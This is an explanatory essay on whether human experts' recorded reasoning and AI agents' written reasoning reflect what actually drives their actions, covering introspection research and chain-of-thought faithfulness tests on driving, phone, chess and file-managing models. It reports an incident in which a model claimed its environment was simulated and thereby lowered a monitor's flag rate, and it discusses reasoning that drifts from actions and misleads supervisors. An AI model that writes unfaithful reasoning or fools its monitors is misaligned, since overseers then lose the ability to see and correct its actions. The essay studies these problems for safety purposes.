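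The result means that checking the actions in an expert trace does not check what an agent will learn from the reasoning. Suppose the bookkeeper says, "I could just change 1180 to 412 and nobody would notice, but I'll enter the new one." The recording would still pass the verifier. An agent trained on it may learn to look for alterations that nobody would notice, and may sometimes make one.

Deleting every mention of wrongdoing would be too crude a filter, because the responses that cut Claude's misconduct to 3% also discussed forbidden options, such as falsifying performance data. Those responses gave ethical reasons for rejecting the options, while many of the suspicious programming examples went on to the correct code without giving any. Neither experiment tested whether an explicit objection makes the difference, but reviewers could sensibly look for one.

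The reviewer also needs to see the actions without the reasoning. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the software-library incident when its input included the model's claims that everything was simulated, and about 50% when those claims were hidden.

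## How accurately experts report the reasons for their decisions

A reviewer can check a bookkeeper's recorded reasoning for signs of cheating, but can't tell from the words alone whether the bookkeeper acted on that reasoning. A bookkeeper who opened the top message in the inbox out of habit may sincerely say they chose it because the newer invoice was probably a correction. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how often such explanations are true. Much of the disagreement is about how accuracy depends on how and when the person is asked, both of which a developer collecting expert traces can control.

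### Reasons that an outsider could have guessed

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, they look for a plausible cause and report that. In one of the paper's studies, 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the interviewer suggested it.

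Nisbett and Bellows measured these errors more systematically in an experiment. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counseling job at a crisis center. The researchers varied whether readers were told each of five facts: that the applicant was attractive, had a superb academic record, had spilled coffee at the interview, had been in a serious car accident, and would meet the reader. They could calculate each fact's actual effect by comparing the average ratings from readers who were told it with those from readers who weren't.

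The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. Another group, the observers, saw no file and guessed how facts like these would influence their own judgments. The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of estimates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Quality rated | Readers' reports and actual effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
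|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers accurately reported what influenced their judgments of intelligence, where people know that an academic record should count, but the observers guessed these influences equally accurately. For the other qualities, the readers' reports bore little relation to the actual effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on the same common beliefs about what influences people. They proposed that a report should count as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an informed observer's guess.

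A language model that writes reasons for a logged action is also an observer. If experts can't explain their decisions more accurately than an observer can, their recorded reasoning is no more accurate than reasoning a model reconstructs from the log, and developers have one less reason to pay for the recordings.

The experiment is weaker evidence than its correlations suggest, because each correlation rests on only five facts and critics have disputed the statistics. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have responded to what the experimenters seemed to expect. It also rejects the comparison with observers as a test. A man who dislikes a stranger for hitting him knows the reason, even though an observer would guess the same one.

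Nisbett and Wilson picked situations in which they expected errors in people's reports of their reasons, and they accepted that people who paid close attention to their thinking might do better. They expected accurate reports when the true cause is noticeable and plausible, or when a profession teaches explicit rules, as it does for university admissions officers and auto mechanics. A bookkeeper's remark about a replaced invoice meets these conditions, but a habit of opening the top message does not.

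### Thinking aloud and explaining

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the inaccurate reports came from asking people for information they had never attended to. In their model, people can report whatever is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items and can lose them within seconds when attention shifts. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 can report reaching 315, the first partial product, but not how they know that 3 plus 4 is 7, because that answer simply comes to mind.

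In this model, thinking aloud differs from explaining. A bookkeeper who mutters "1192 replaces this one" while reading the invoice is voicing a thought already in mind. Putting an image or a layout into words takes a little longer but shouldn't change the thought. Answering a question such as "Why did you void 1180?" takes further thought, and the bookkeeper may work out a reason instead of remembering one. Leading questions make this worse. Asked "Did you check whether it was a correction?", a bookkeeper who never thought about it may answer yes, whereas one who brings up the correction unprompted has probably considered it.

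Experts can report their reasons more accurately right after a decision, when some of the thoughts behind it are still in short-term memory. Later, they have to retrieve those thoughts from long-term memory, where similar cases blur together. A general question such as "How do you handle corrections?" encourages the expert to offer a theory of how they work. Ericsson and Simon prefer questions about a specific event. For example, researchers once asked pilots returning from combat to recall one occasion when they felt disoriented and describe what they saw, heard or felt.

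Many of the studies in Nisbett and Wilson's review fell short of these standards. For example, no woman who read about the spilled coffee had also rated the applicant without it, so none could remember what difference it made. This explains the error but doesn't help a developer much, because the coffee, or the position of the stockings, can still influence a decision without appearing in the trace.

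The two sides also interpret one classic experiment differently. In 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Most soon thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some had earlier seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that instead. Nisbett and Wilson took this as evidence that even the correct reports were guesses. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't report it said the answer had come to them all at once, and Ericsson and Simon's model predicts that people will have little to report in such cases.

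Reports made during a task can match behavior very closely. In a card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people stated a rule on each trial and then placed a card. The placement contradicted the stated rule on only 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than most expert work, and saying the rule aloud may have made people more likely to follow it.

The revised edition of *Protocol Analysis* (Ericsson and Simon, 1993) reviews a further decade of evidence, including evidence on whether reporting one's thoughts changes them.

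### Whether talking changes the decision

An accurate report of a decision is less useful if asking for it changed the decision. Fox, Ericsson and Best combined the results of 94 studies on this question in 2011. According to a later review, *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, they found that people performed about the same when they only voiced their current thoughts, and better when also asked to explain. Asking experts for explanations may therefore produce better demonstrations, but these are less like the experts' usual work. The review adds that the effect may depend on the task. An average across studies can also hide problems in fast work, as when the players stood still while they talked.

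Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, found that putting thoughts into words can make people worse at solving insight problems, puzzles on which people usually get stuck and then suddenly see the answer. In one example, a father dies in a car accident and his son is taken to a hospital, where the doctor says, "This child is my son!" Readers who assume that the doctor is a man can't see that she is the boy's mother. People who stopped partway through such problems to describe their strategies solved fewer of them than people who spent the break on something unrelated. Thinking aloud throughout, without being asked for explanations, also lowered success on insight problems but had no effect on other problems. The harm persisted when the researchers encouraged people to try different approaches.

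Schooler and colleagues suggest that talking draws attention to thoughts that are easy to put into words and away from the memory search that produces an insight. Later evidence is mixed. Ball and colleagues found no difference in how many people eventually solved insight problems, but fewer of those who thought aloud had solved them until more than halfway through the time allowed. A short recording session could therefore make an expert look worse at a hard diagnosis than they are.

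Giving reasons can also change a judgment of quality. In an earlier experiment that Schooler and colleagues describe, people who simply tasted and rated several strawberry jams agreed well with professional tasters. People who wrote down reasons for their preferences before rating the jams agreed little with the professionals, but their ratings closely matched their written reasons. A developer who compared those reasons with those ratings would think the traces were excellent, even though asking for reasons had made the judgments worse.

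### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested people's explanations in cases where the researchers could be certain that something was wrong. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the person the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. On three of the fifteen pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

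People noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. On the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by naming a feature that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. A few people mentioned a feature of the face they had chosen, such as a smile when the face in the photograph they were holding was solemn, so they still had some memory of the original decision.

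Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, repeated the swap with jam and tea. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

The confidence and detail of an explanation are therefore poor evidence that it is true. The risk of false explanations in expert traces is greatest when people explain an action they have just seen on a screen, such as when they comment on a replay or approve a step an agent proposed. If an explanation request shows the wrong click, the expert may explain it without objecting. However, these experiments used matters of taste, where neither choice is wrong. A bookkeeper would be more likely to notice that someone had swapped "Void" for "Save". The experiments also tested only explanations given after the choice, so they are not evidence against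 thinking aloud.

### Why practice makes a skill harder to describe

Experts may be able to report less of their reasoning than the volunteers in most of these experiments, even though they know more. Ericsson and Simon argue that with practice, a person carries out the intermediate steps of a task without passing them through short-term memory. They compare this to compiling a computer program, which makes it run much faster but no longer exposes each step. For example, a new bookkeeper consciously checks whether there is an older invoice and whether it is still unpaid, but after twenty years may look at the screen and click without noticing those steps.

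Laboratory evidence supports this account. In a 1966 experiment, people memorized word pairs that they could link through a third word learned earlier. Just after learning the pairs, most said they had used at least one such link. Reports of links were significantly less common in a group that went through the list ten more times. Similarly, chess grandmasters thinking aloud often leave out what led them to recognize a good move.

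Studies of *cognitive task analysis* show how much experts can leave out. In this method, an interviewer takes an expert through a job step by step and asks what they look for and decide at each point. For the 2014 paper *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts in the Teaching of Procedural Skills*, Sullivan and colleagues filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck, then compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from interviews with experts. On average, the three left out 51% of the actions, 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. Prompting during the interviews raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%.

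Three people and one operation are too small a sample to establish a general rate, and the list may lack steps that no expert mentioned. The lessons were also descriptions of a procedure, not thoughts spoken during a real case. Still, the pattern is unfavorable for expert traces, because the missing decisions are what the recorded reasoning was supposed to add. A screen recording already captures the actions, whether or not the expert mentions them.

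A report that omits some reasons can still be accurate about the ones it gives. Ericsson and Simon treat a verbal report as much better evidence for what it contains than for what it omits. According to *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, physicians who think aloud during a diagnosis skip automatic steps and may also say what they think a listening researcher will approve of.

### Comparing stated reasons with many decisions

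One decision rarely reveals what an expert relied on, but a hundred may. *Policy capturing* estimates how much weight a person gives each piece of information, called a cue, from a large set of their judgments. Suppose a loan officer scores 100 applicants on the basis of income, debts and years in their current job. The researcher fits the equation

score = b₀ + b₁ · income + b₂ · debts + b₃ · years + error

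after putting the three cues on a common scale. The relative weight of cue k is then

wₖ = |bₖ| / (|b₁| + |b₂| + |b₃|)

If the fitted values are 1.4, −0.5 and 0.1, the weights are 70%, 25% and 5%. An officer who reports weights of 40%, 30% and 30% relies on income much more than they think.

Studies of this kind tested clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality tests and stockbrokers judging shares from figures such as earnings and growth. A 1971 review by Slovic and Lichtenstein found serious discrepancies between the weights experts stated and the weights fitted to their decisions in every study that compared them. Nisbett and Wilson gave more importance to the fact that almost all the studies had found at least some agreement. They called this nearly the only evidence of accurate reports outside research on simple learning. But they doubted that the agreement came from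 self-observation, since both professions teach explicit rules about which cues matter. They suggested asking experts for their weights before they see any cases, or asking what weights a colleague would use. If these answers predict the expert's decisions as well as the expert's later report does, the later report adds nothing.

The method can't separate the weights of cues that always occur together, such as small orders and new customers in the refund log. Its equation also assumes that everyone weighs all the cues and adds them up, but many people take shortcuts, such as considering only the most important cue. Someone who accurately describes a shortcut may then look mistaken because the researcher fitted the wrong equation.

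In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies to watch, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts. Morris and colleagues also fitted several possible methods of choosing to each person's decisions. Only 40% of people had used the full weigh-and-add method that the older studies assumed.

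Observers saw another person's choices and earned money for correctly working out how that person had decided. The table gives the average correlation between reported and fitted weights for both groups, and the share of choosers who described their whole method correctly. Random guessing would be right one time in six.

| Choices | Choosers' weights | Observers' weights | Choosers with the method fully right |
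|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 0.80 | 0.63 | 35% |
| Homes, different pairs for each person | 0.86 | – | 36% |
| Movies | 0.57 | 0.32 | 47% |

The choosers passed Nisbett and Wilson's test. For homes, their reports explained about twice as much of the variation in fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for movies about five times as much. Many people had chosen homes by a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. When Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the correlation for homes, most guessed too low. The average answer was 0.44, and only three people said 0.80.

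This is good evidence that people are partly aware of how they choose, and that recorded reasoning can contain information an observer would miss. But the conditions favored accurate reports. The attributes were listed on the screen, the researchers had told participants at the start to notice how they were choosing, and the participants were ordinary adults without years of practice that might have made their choices automatic. Even so, most of them misdescribed some part of their method.

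Accuracy also ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so a developer can't identify accurate reporters by asking experts how well they know themselves.

Morris and colleagues' result may not hold for every kind of choice. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people choose between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% named the attribute with the largest weight in a model fitted to their choices, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing. But each person made just 27 choices, so the fitted weights may have been too imprecise to show who was right.

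### Checks on an expert's stated reasons

Developers can test some of an expert's stated reasons, especially in a training environment, where they can present the same case again with one detail changed.

A developer can test an expert's stated reasons by giving them to someone else and asking that person to predict the expert's decisions in cases they haven't seen. The test needs a baseline, because a colleague may predict most decisions without reading the reasons. If a colleague correctly predicts 80% of a loan officer's decisions from the applications alone and 85% after also reading the officer's reasons, the reasons improved accuracy by 5 percentage points.

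This test can also reveal missing information. In an experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, people learned to recognize members of a category, wrote down their rules and sorted a set of examples. A week later they sorted the examples again using only the written rules, and strangers also sorted them using those rules. The participants' second sorts were closer to the strangers' sorts than to their own first ones, so they had known something they didn't write down. All the sorts were fairly similar, which suggests that the rules captured most of what the participants knew.

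A stated reason can predict an expert's actions without being the real one. For example, an expert who says "I open the likely correction" may just be opening the top message. Both reasons predict the same clicks as long as the likely correction is the newest message and the inbox lists the newest first. A reason that predicts poorly may still be true but incomplete.

**Changing the cited factor.** The developer can separate those two explanations by resetting the invoice task, listing the oldest message first and seeing whether the bookkeeper still opens the March 17 message. This is the strongest of the three checks because it tests a cause directly. It works best when the changed case is mixed in with many others, so that the bookkeeper doesn't recognize it. The developer should also repeat some cases unchanged, because people sometimes decide differently for no apparent reason.

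The stated reason may be real even if removing it leaves the decision unchanged, because the bookkeeper may have had two reasons, each sufficient alone. The check also covers only the factors someone thinks to change. Nisbett and Wilson were no better than their participants at predicting which factors would matter, so a developer's guesses may miss the real cause too. If each expert sees only one version of a case, the comparison shows what influences the group on average, but not whether a particular expert's report was right.

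**Comparing live and recalled reports.** The developer has some experts think aloud during a task and others describe their thoughts only afterwards. Reasons that are common in the recalled reports but rare in the live ones are probably later additions. The groups are separate because experts who had thought aloud could later repeat what they said. A third group that works in silence would show whether talking changed the decisions. If the experts comment on a replay, the developer can also insert a few actions they never took, a method adapted from Johansson and colleagues. An expert who readily explains these is probably also constructing reasons after the fact for the real actions.

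A report given during the task is an imperfect standard for checking one given afterward, because it may omit everything that practice has made automatic. Agreement between the two is also weak evidence that they are accurate, because an expert can think of the same plausible but false explanation both times.

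## Whether trained agents act on the reasoning they write

Developers can test whether a trained agent acts on the reasoning it writes, a property called faithfulness, by changing the text and checking whether the action changes. This works because the agent reads its reasoning back before it acts. Nobody can edit a human expert's thoughts in this way, so faithfulness is easier to test than the accuracy of experts' reports of their own reasoning. Researchers have tested faithfulness in language models, phone agents, robots and driving systems.

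### Why the training loss allows reasoning that does nothing

The training loss for an expert trace has one term for the reasoning, −log p(r | h), and one for the action, −log p(a | h, r). Only the action term could tie the two together, and the model can make it small by relying on the history alone. Suppose the model already gives the click on "Void" a probability of 0.98 from the screen. The action term is then about 0.02, so even perfect use of the bookkeeper's remark could lower it by only 0.02. Over a whole dataset, the most that the reasoning can take off the average action loss is

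H(a | h) − H(a | h, r) = I(a; r | h)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the action, and I is how much the reasoning reveals about the action beyond what the history reveals. If the screen settles the action, I is zero, and a policy that ignores its reasoning fits the data as well as one that follows it.

The data also contains no examples in which a remark points to one button and the screen points to another. The remark about paying twice comes before a click on "Void", on a screen where "Void" is the right button. Only an example where the two differ could distinguish a policy that follows the remark from one that follows the screen.

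Some agents are built in a way that makes it easy to bypass the reasoning they write. In NVIDIA's Alpamayo driving models, a language model takes in camera images and writes a short reason for the next maneuver, and a second network, the action expert, produces the car's path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes separate training losses for the text and the path. The action expert receives the language model's internal states for the images and the car's recent motion as well as for the written reason, so it can plan a path without using the reason. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of these models, the company also did not use the action expert's errors to adjust the language model, so training the action expert did nothing to make the written reason more useful for planning.

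### Three ways to test the link

Two papers from 2023 established the usual tests. Turpin and colleagues showed that a superficial cue in the prompt could lead a language model to an answer that its written reasoning justified on other grounds. Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. Models could still reach the correct answer after the cuts and mistakes, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024).

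In the editing test, the tester rewrites an agent's reasoning to support a different action, leaves the screen and the history unchanged, and checks whether the agent's action changes to match. Because any change of wording may shift the action a little, the tester also runs the test with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning. The effect of the meaning is the change caused by the edit minus the change caused by the paraphrase.

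In the second test, the tester cuts the reasoning off after one sentence, then after two, and so on, and asks for an action each time. If the agent already clicks "Void" after writing "Two invoices for one month", its later remark about paying twice did not determine the click.

In the third test, a reader, usually another model, predicts the agent's action from its unaltered reasoning. In a harder version, the reader predicts what the agent would do if the case changed. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the reader sees a model's explanation of one answer and predicts its answer to an altered question. The reader is warned that the model is sometimes wrong. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, describes altering a factor that the model called decisive in its reasoning.

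These tests can disagree. A reader can predict an action from reasoning that had no effect on it if both fit the situation. An agent may also ignore an edited thought because the screen plainly contradicts it, as its user would want. Ignoring an edited thought is therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness when the thought was plausible.

Models trained to reason at length write more faithful reasoning than ordinary models, but it still doesn't always reflect how they reached their answers, as Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reports. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking were substantially more faithful than models without such training, though the test used only one kind of planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) planted no hints and still found unfaithful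 reasoning, though less of it in reasoning models. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two logically opposed questions and changes its argument to fit.

### Cars that ignore their reasons, and agents that follow them

Driving models have done badly on the editing test. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) describes inserting reasons for emergency braking, turning aside and accelerating hard into the same scene. The planned paths were nearly identical whenever the model had its camera images or the car's recent motion. Alpamayo-1.5 showed no measurable response even when both were removed, while OpenREAD responded slightly once the images were removed.

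*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models with the paraphrase control. One edit to the written reasoning changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and moved a stopped truck described there to the other side of the road. Changing the meaning of the reasoning changed the car's path much less than blanking the cameras did. In one of the four models, ORION, the planner receives only an internal signal from the language model, not the written words.

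Other agents do follow edited reasoning. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested a robot policy that reads an instruction, writes a chain of reasoning and then moves. When the instruction was changed to name the wrong object, inserting the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points. Naming the wrong object in the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points, even though the instruction was correct.

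*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a strong link between written reasoning and actions in language models that manage files by typing commands. It used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a log file was locked. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in only 18 of 114 pairs when it was unlocked, and in 4 when it was locked. When the researchers supplied the reasoning from the other prompt in the pair, the command followed that reasoning and contradicted the history. In a harder version, the lock changed once before the decision. Without reasoning, the model tended to act on the outdated value, moving the file in 17 pairs when it was now locked and in 4 when it was now unlocked.

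The difference probably comes from how much the agent can work out without writing. A car's path over the next few seconds is largely predictable from its present motion and the view ahead, so written reasoning can add little. Keeping track of a lock that has changed takes an intermediate step, which these models evidently need to write down.

### Chess players trained on moves or on lines of play

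Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, studied how fine-tuning data affects the link between a model's written reasoning and its actions after reinforcement learning. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which produced a legal chess move in only 8% of test positions, and fine-tuned it on two main kinds of data from a chess engine. A best-move example gives a position and the engine's move, like a one-step action log. A best-line example gives four to six moves of best play by both sides, then the resulting change in the engine's evaluation. It shows what the engine calculated would follow its move, but gives no reasons in words.

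Each large run used 60 million tokens. Dionisopoulos and colleagues mixed in smaller amounts of other data, including another model's written reasoning about chess. They then applied reinforcement learning on about 16,000 problems, with eight attempts at each. The model had to play a move, pick the best or worst of five moves, or list a piece's legal moves, and the reward depended on its answer. A third run used both datasets, one after the other, before reinforcement learning.

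| After reinforcement learning | Best moves | Best lines | Best moves, then best lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves played | 98% | 93% | 98% |
| Average rank of legal moves played (1 is best, 0 is worst) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Correct choice among five moves | 59% | 60% | 63% |
| Moves mentioned in the reasoning that were legal | 83% | 88% | 90% |
| Reasoning quality (1–10) | 2.2 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

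Before reinforcement learning, all three models scored about 5 for reasoning quality. The score is the average of another model's (gpt-oss-120b) ratings for effectiveness, efficiency and faithfulness. Faithfulness here means that the reasoning agrees with the final move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that the best-move model became unfaithful during reinforcement learning, while the models trained on lines of play largely stayed faithful.

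In one published example, the best-move model's written reasoning discusses moving its king to f2 and the need for more active rooks. The model then plays a pawn from b2 to b3, a move the reasoning never mentioned. The judge gave this 1 out of 10 for faithfulness. The model's play had improved greatly, and the share of legal moves among those it mentioned had risen from 48% to 83%. Its statements about the board had therefore become more accurate, even as they lost their connection to the moves it chose.

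The researchers suggest that best-move training makes the model good at choosing moves directly but leaves it poor at putting chess into words, so it may be rationalizing a move it has "already decided". Training on lines of play may instead teach it how moves lead to one another and how good the result is. The training loss is consistent with this explanation. Once a model can predict the right move from the position, its reasoning does little to improve the prediction, and rewarding the answer does nothing to reconnect the reasoning to the move.

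The contrast is less clear in the smaller runs, which used 15 million tokens, because reasoning quality also fell after training on best lines, from 4.7 to 3.1 with mixed data and from 4.2 to 2.4 without it. Faithfulness is only a third of this score and may have fallen less. The study used one base model, and the judge's faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.68 and 0.43 with blind ratings by two of the researchers. Nobody edited the reasoning to see whether the move changed, so the results show that the best-line model's reasoning agreed with its moves, but not that it caused them.

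### Phone agents that say one thing and do another

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the reader test to six phone-operating agents. The reader, a model trained to operate phones, received an agent's reasoning, the screenshot and any earlier steps, and inferred which action the reasoning implied. Dong and colleagues then compared both the inferred action and the agent's actual action with the recorded correct one. They call it an *execution gap* when the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent takes a wrong one, and a *reasoning gap* when the agent takes the correct action but the reasoning implies a different one.

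In 14 of the 18 pairings of six agents with three benchmarks, the agent's written reasoning implied the right action more often than the agent took it. The table shows the three agents for which Dong and colleagues also checked the reader against human judges.

| Agent | Benchmark | Execution gap | Reasoning gap | Reader's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AITZ | 3.5% | 9.4% | 22.6% |
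| | CAGUI | 2.3% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| | AndroidControl | 8.7% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AITZ | 11.9% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| | CAGUI | 15.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| | AndroidControl | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AITZ | 10.3% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| | CAGUI | 21.8% | 2.9% | 21.1% |
| | AndroidControl | 12.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

The reader's error rates in the last column make the gaps in the other two columns hard to trust. Each time the reader misjudges a thought, it either creates a false gap or hides a real one, and in three of the nine rows its error rate is larger than both gaps combined. The reader also sees the screen, so it may work out the right action from it when the agent's thought was vague, which would inflate the execution gap.

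Some of the gaps are not contradictions between reasoning and action. In the published example of a reasoning gap, an agent looking for podcasts in a news app decides to "click the back button in the top left corner", then presses the phone's own back key, which is the recorded correct action. The reader presumably inferred a tap on the screen, so the step counts as correct action with wrong reasoning, although the agent did roughly what it had said. Similarly, an agent that names the right button but taps just beside it has an execution gap caused by poor aim.

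The method also misses some contradictions. When the thought and the action are both wrong, it counts the step as "both wrong", even if the agent took a different wrong action from the one it proposed in its thought.

Larger versions of UI-TARS had smaller gaps of both kinds on AndroidControl, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Dong and colleagues put the execution gap of the largest version, with 72 billion parameters, above 10%, yet they list a smaller gap, 9.2%, for a 7-billion-parameter version on the same benchmark.

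### Rewarding a car for doing what it says

*Alpamayo-R1* describes an attempt to directly train the link between written reasoning and action. NVIDIA began with 700,000 video clips, each with a short written account of why the driver acted. To keep hindsight out of the human-written accounts, annotators first marked the factors that mattered using only the two seconds of video before the decision. They then watched the next six seconds, named the decision and explained it using only the factors they had marked. People produced about a tenth of the labels, and models such as GPT-5 produced the rest.

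Fine-tuning on this data reduced the error in the predicted path on difficult scenes to 0.87 meters, compared with 0.99 for a model trained on paths alone. But according to the report, training on reasons and paths together does not ensure that they agree, so NVIDIA added a reward for agreement during reinforcement learning. A program translates the planned path into simple maneuvers, such as slowing gently or steering left, and extracts the intended maneuver from the written reason. The reward is 1 if the two match in both speed and direction, and 0 if they don't or if the program can't interpret the reason.

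| Training of a 0.5-billion-parameter model | Reasoning grade (0–5) | Reason matches path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for good reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for matching | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only good reasoning improved the model's written reasons but made its planned path less likely to match them. A language model graded each reason by its similarity to the reference account, so the driving model could earn this reward even when its path didn't follow its reasoning. When training also rewarded the match between the two, the path became more accurate as well. At a stop sign, the fine-tuned model had written that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped partway and never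 resumed. After reinforcement learning, the path included both the stop and the acceleration.

The reward measures whether the reason and the path agree, and a model can make them agree without using the reason to choose the path. It can derive both from the same images, or write a reason to suit the path it is going to produce. The editing tests suggest that something like this happens in Alpamayo-1.5, which also went through reinforcement learning but did not respond to inserted reasons. This evidence is indirect because nobody ran those tests on the small model in the table. The version of Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had received only fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning.

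A reward based on how the model acts in changed cases would be harder to earn this way. If the model writes that it is slowing for a pedestrian, the developer can remove the pedestrian from the images and check whether the car still slows. Manalu and colleagues built such edited scenes for testing by erasing the object mentioned in each model's reasoning.

### What a supervisor can learn from the reasoning

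If a supervisor only wants to predict an agent's next action, it is enough that the written reasoning usually agrees with the action. If a car's written reason matches its planned path 85% of the time, a supervisor who relies on the reason will be wrong about roughly one plan in seven, and the planned path itself is a better guide. To predict what the agent would do in other circumstances, or to change its behavior by correcting its reasoning, the supervisor needs the action to depend on the text.

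Agents are most likely to act on the reasoning they write when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing, as with the changing file lock. If a plan needs several written steps, a reader has a chance to object before the agent acts. The robot experiment also shows that a person can correct such an agent by rewriting its thoughts, and that an attacker can misdirect it the same way.

Readable reasoning is most likely to mislead users who read it instead of checking the action. Dong and colleagues warn that users may authorize a harmful action because the reasoning shown with it sounds plausible. For example, an agent that writes "I'll save this as a draft" may be about to tap "Send". An approval request should therefore show the exact button or command next to the agent's stated reason.

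*Lie to Me* distinguishes faithfulness from *monitorability*, because a model can seem faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. Suppose a support agent approves a refund only when the order is small and the customer is new, but writes only that the order is small. Editing the order size in its reasoning would change the decision, so the agent would pass a faithfulness test based on such edits. But a supervisor reading the reasoning would not learn that the agent refuses refunds to returning customers.

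Nobody has shown that starting from human reasoning keeps an agent's reasoning readable and faithful through later reinforcement learning. DeepSeek gave R1 human-like examples but also rewarded it for keeping to one language. The chess study shows that earlier training data can affect whether an agent's actions keep matching its reasoning, but its data came from an engine and other models. *Alpamayo-R1* comes closest, since people wrote some of its reasons. When the model was rewarded for writing reasoning that resembled the reference accounts, the reasoning improved, but its agreement with the driving path fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

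Even if a human style survived reinforcement learning, it would be weak evidence that the reasoning is faithful. When the action doesn't depend on the text, rewarding the action doesn't consistently favor any wording, so a bookkeeper's phrases could persist without affecting what the agent does. A direct experiment would be to fine-tune two copies of one model on the same actions, one with recorded reasoning and the other with reconstructed reasoning, then put both through the same reinforcement learning and repeat the editing test at intervals.
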